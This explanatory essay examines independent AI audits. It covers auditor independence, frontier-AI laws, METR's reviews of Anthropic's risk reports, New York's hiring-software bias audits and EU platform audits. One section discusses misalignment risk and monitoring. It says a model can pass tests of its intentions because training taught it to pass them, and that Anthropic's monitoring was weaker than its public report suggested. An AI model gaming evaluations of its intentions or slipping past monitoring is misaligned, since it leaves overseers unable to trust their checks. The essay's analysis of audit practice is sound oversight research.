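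Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but the law has to define what counts as a failure. Even a competent auditor will sometimes pass a bad detector by chance. If customers could sue over every wrong pass, auditors would raise their prices or refuse the work. It makes more sense to hold auditors liable for breaking their own published method, for example by letting the vendor choose the essays. Brundage and colleagues similarly would protect good-faith auditors from lawsuits only if they followed established practice.

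### The limits of independence

A badly designed audit can fail even if nobody influences the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It mentions New York City's law on hiring software, which requires audits that appear too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

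The same group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* explains that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise, but that it is still hard to build a test that measures what the assessor intends. The group has therefore set eight conditions for effective assessment. Its concern with scope addresses a gap in the clearinghouse proposal, because a randomly assigned auditor with a poor brief will still test the wrong thing, even if impartially.

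### Current rules and bills

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California and New York rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. The Federation of American Scientists counts both, along with Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 and the EU's AI Act, among the recent laws that make evaluation central to AI policy. The EU act's code of practice sets out when a developer of a general-purpose model must get an independent assessment.

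Congress has not passed a law of this kind. The main bill before it is the Frontier Act, and Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws, and the new wording could determine whether audits like those in Illinois survive.

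In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, AI companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord doesn't define independence, so each company can decide for itself who counts as independent. In an article responding to the accord, Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, asks who audits the auditors.

Under Anthropic's own published definition, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The evaluators Anthropic has named include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, so a reader of an Accenture evaluation should ask how much that business is worth to Accenture. The open letter's stricter test would rule out any evaluator that has significant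 other business with the company it evaluates.

### Safety audits and accuracy audits

These laws and pledges are mainly about whether developers manage severe risks, such as a model that helps with a cyberattack or escapes human control. An audit of how developers manage those risks doesn't have to measure how often a product makes mistakes, and neither does a certificate for a company's procedures.

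Safety audits also depend more on judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about that risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model can do well on a test of its intentions because it learned during training to pass such tests.

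A stated accuracy figure is much closer to the kind of claim she finds missing. If an auditor reports that the detector flagged 10 of 1,000 essays, a second tester with the same essays and the same version can repeat the count. That possibility discourages cheating, even by an auditor the vendor pays. The choice of auditor matters more when experts assess a company's safeguards, because two experts may read the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either having made a mistake.

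### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which hardly counts as an outside check.

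In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR that month. They could judge whether the argument held together, but had little way to check the evidence behind it.

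Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They might therefore no longer agree once Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

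The public version of the report left out examples that METR could read in the internal one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without their review, outsiders could not have known that the public version made the monitoring look better than it was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, even to the criticism. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto still makes a series of reviews harder to interpret, because readers see only the ones that the company allows.

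METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times, and three of the 2026 reviews followed a pattern:

| Review | What METR could see | Did it agree that the risk was low? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on AI that automates research | The February report and some other non-public material | Yes | The report's evidence didn't establish the conclusion |
| October, on misalignment | The internal August report only | Yes, as a best guess | The evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment |
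| November, on AI that automates research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. Anthropic had drawn on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. A headline such as "outside reviewer agrees" would be accurate for all three reviews but omit the most useful finding in each.

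METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November together with a study of Anthropic's research. A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see that study in full. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

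METR had better access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than leaving the cuts unmarked, because readers can see where they have to take METR's word, but they still can't check the conclusion.

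METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford this because it raises money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. Donations remove the pressure to please a paying client, but METR still depends on companies to give it access. The restricted inquiry at OpenAI had already shown that this dependence can affect what evaluators write.

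### Questions to ask of an audit report

- What exact claim did the auditor check, and for which version of the system?
- Who chose the auditor, and did the company commission other audits that it hasn't published?
- Who paid, and does the auditor have other business with the company or hope for some?
- What did the auditor see or test directly, and what did it accept on the company's word?
- Could the company veto or cut the report, and did any cuts remove evidence that the conclusion depends on?
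- Did the auditor find the company's evidence sufficient, or agree with the conclusion for other reasons?
- What change to the system or its use would make the finding out of date?

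## Whether audits improve anything

Critics argue that external audits reassure the public without improving the systems. In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for one version of this, which NTIA describes as using weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's performance or risks. Other critics object that auditors have no agreed standards, measure the wrong things, or produce reports that are out of date by the time anyone reads them. Some also argue that audits hurt competition, because an audit can cost a small company almost as much as a large one. An audit can have one of these faults without the others, so a rigorous audit may still come too late.

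New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of these criticisms. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

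### What New York's bias audits calculate

For software that picks which applicants go forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. The result is called the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is

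$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 from continuing to use the software.

The impact ratio doesn't measure how well the software chooses employees. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found fake scores from a random-number generator in one audit's test data. Of the audit reports, 75% used data from real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest had used.

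Some software gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers rarely draw the line there. Suppose an employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 200. The numbers are invented:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
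| Got an interview | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The published audit would include the 1.0. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued before the law took effect that its scoring measure couldn't reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which later performed many of these audits, so they had little commercial reason to criticise the measure.

Missing data can also hide a problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose 50 more people in the first example hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

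Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Vendors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. These cases fit the definition of audit-washing, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. But the researchers didn't survey job applicants, so it is unclear how many found the audits reassuring.

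### Which employers publish one

Local Law 144 covers hiring software only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

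Researchers have found few published audits, although they counted in different ways:

- *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months.
- Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.
- Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports. These covered 116 audits, because one report can deal with several tools or jobs.

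A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may consider itself exempt, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders who count the employers that comply still can't calculate how many others are breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers thought lawyers might advise a company that ignoring the law was less risky than publishing evidence for such a lawsuit.

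In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This could mean that employers were hiding bad results or that most of the software treated groups similarly. Some employers did publish unfavourable results, since 53% of audits in the larger sample had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two percentages are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

### The comptroller's review

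New York State's comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

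The department relied on complaints to find violations, but few complaints could have reached it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, operators misrouted 75% of them. Applicants may also have no way of knowing that software rejected them unless the employer tells them. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

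Nobody knows whether the law has made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change in a ratio meant the vendor had altered the software. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results. A law could prevent this cheaply by requiring employers to file every audit in a public archive.

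### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year, Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains, "at its own expense". The auditors check compliance with the Act's duties, including the reporting of moderation errors. The first 19 services published their reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had audited 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

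KPMG counts adverse or qualified overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services. But Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations, and a service can get either opinion without failing on the most important ones. Most conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce risks to society were positive, sometimes with comments, and only X (formerly Twitter) received any negative ones.

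Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, gives several reasons to doubt the positive conclusions:

- Auditors often adopted the platform's own definition of a legal duty. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as within 72 hours, and EY's contract said it would not interpret the law.
- EY reached no conclusion on 14 of the provisions that applied to Facebook, because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY hadn't seen.
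- There was little sign of large-scale testing. To check one duty, EY inspected a submission through Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and confirmed that an automatic receipt followed.
- EY, KPMG and Deloitte included statements that they were giving no assurance about how the platforms' algorithms worked.

Holznagel read most but not all of the reports and used EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as his main examples. He also found the reports useful because outsiders can now see the definitions that platforms use internally and argue that those definitions are too lenient. Zornetta (2026) examined all 19 audits and likewise found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency.

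X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions even on duties the Commission was investigating, and found that X had failed to assess some of the risks from its recommendation software and advertising. X declined to follow the related recommendations, arguing that the Commission might eventually interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

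In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it based the fine on its own investigation. Albert concludes that the audits currently add little on risks to society, but he wrote only weeks after the second round of reports, too early to judge whether other platforms had improved in response to the first round.

### Standards, late reports and cost

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed the field and recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, with the main findings disclosed so that other experts could review them. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit of the most powerful models involves.

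New York's auditors apply even a precise formula in different ways. Impact ratios should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Auditors also differ in how much they check. The law requires only the analysis of impact ratios, but *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audit criteria that cover the company's governance and risk assessment.

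NTIA found that commenters disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before everyone had agreed on the criteria. Such audits are clearly possible for a narrow claim. Buolamwini and Gebru audited face analysis without an official standard, and everyone could understand an error rate on a described set of photographs. The lack of standards matters much more when an auditor has to decide whether a platform has done enough to protect public debate.

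Audit results can be out of date by the time anyone uses them. Google's second audit under the Digital Services Act covered the year to the end of May 2025, and platforms published that round of reports in late November, when the evidence was between six and 18 months old. Under Local Law 144, an employer can rely on an audit for a year, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones. A delay of this length does little harm to a description of a company's complaints procedure, but it can make an error rate useless if the vendor has since replaced the model.

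**Cost.** A $20,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a vendor with $200,000 in annual sales, but only 0.1% for one with $20 million. Direct evidence that audits have driven small AI companies out of business is hard to find, however. Staffing adds to the cost. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

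Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the EU does for those with fewer than 45 million users. They can also let companies share an audit. New York allows auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same software, and Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others. Sharing saves money, but readers can't tell how the software treats applicants at any one employer, which may set its own threshold. It would be better for the vendor to pay for one thorough test of the software, and for each employer to check the selection rates at its own threshold.

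### What happened after *Gender Shades*

Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to *Gender Shades* is the best-known evidence that an audit can improve AI products. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply at the three companies *Gender Shades* audited, but were still high at Amazon and Kairos, which it had not audited.

A later test makes it more likely that the publicity was responsible. *Saving Face* (2020) repeated the gender task on photographs of celebrities. The gap in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, another vendor. By then the follow-up had named Amazon too, and Amazon had released an update. If face analysis had been improving across the industry, Clarifai's gap should have shrunk as well.

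The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Microsoft and Amazon are much larger than Clarifai and might have fixed the problem anyway. The improvement was also narrow. The researchers found large gaps between groups on other tasks, and they suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the task the auditor tests. Such a fix would still help a buyer who uses the product for that task, but the risk of narrow fixes is a strong reason to choose the task carefully.

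The follow-up also suggests that stale audit results can be a sign of improvement. The error rates in *Gender Shades* soon went out of date because the companies had released better software.

Firmer evidence of cause and effect comes from outside AI. In the Gujarat experiment, the factories with randomly assigned auditors also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The other factories were audited too, so the result shows that reliable audits work better than unreliable ones. It doesn't show how either compares with having no audit.

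### Who acts on the findings

Diakopoulos replies to the critics that an audit only produces information, which regulators, courts, citizens' groups and others must understand and use to hold anyone to account. The better the information, the less room a company has to dispute what it means. On this view, New York's auditors aren't to blame for the city seldom looking for violations.

This is a fair defence of auditors but a weaker defence of laws that require audits. Local Law 144 relies largely on job applicants to act on the published results. An applicant who needs work can hardly turn down every employer with a poor impact ratio, and most employers in the samples published no ratio. The agency that enforces the law checks whether employers publish audits, while other agencies deal with discrimination. Lawmakers who require an audit should also decide who will read it and what that reader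 can do about a bad result.

| Audit | What the auditor reported | Who could act on it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* and its follow-up | Error rates for named products | The companies, whose customers could read the results | Error rates fell on the audited task |
| Gujarat factories with assigned auditors | Pollution readings that engineers might recheck | A regulator with power to punish factories | Pollution fell |
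| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios, often from several employers' combined data | Job applicants and the city | Unknown |
| X's first audit under the Digital Services Act | Gaps in how X assessed risks | X and the European Commission | X rejected the recommendations on risk and changed auditor |

In the two cases with a measured improvement, the auditor reported a number that someone else could check, and the audited business could fix the problem. Microsoft could retrain a classifier, and a factory could treat its waste. It is much less clear what would make X's recommendation software safe enough, so X could more easily dispute its auditor's findings.

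Pressure on the company also mattered. No rule required the face-analysis companies to respond to *Gender Shades*, but a published comparison with named competitors could lose them customers. X could dismiss its auditor, but the companies in *Gender Shades* had no power over the researchers. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and researchers are more likely to write about audits with striking results than about ones that everybody ignored.

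New York may soon provide a better test. The department that enforces Local Law 144 has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among its targets. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how software used for such decisions affects employees. If the department starts penalising employers for missing or defective audits, researchers could compare the impact ratios before and after, provided the old reports still exist.
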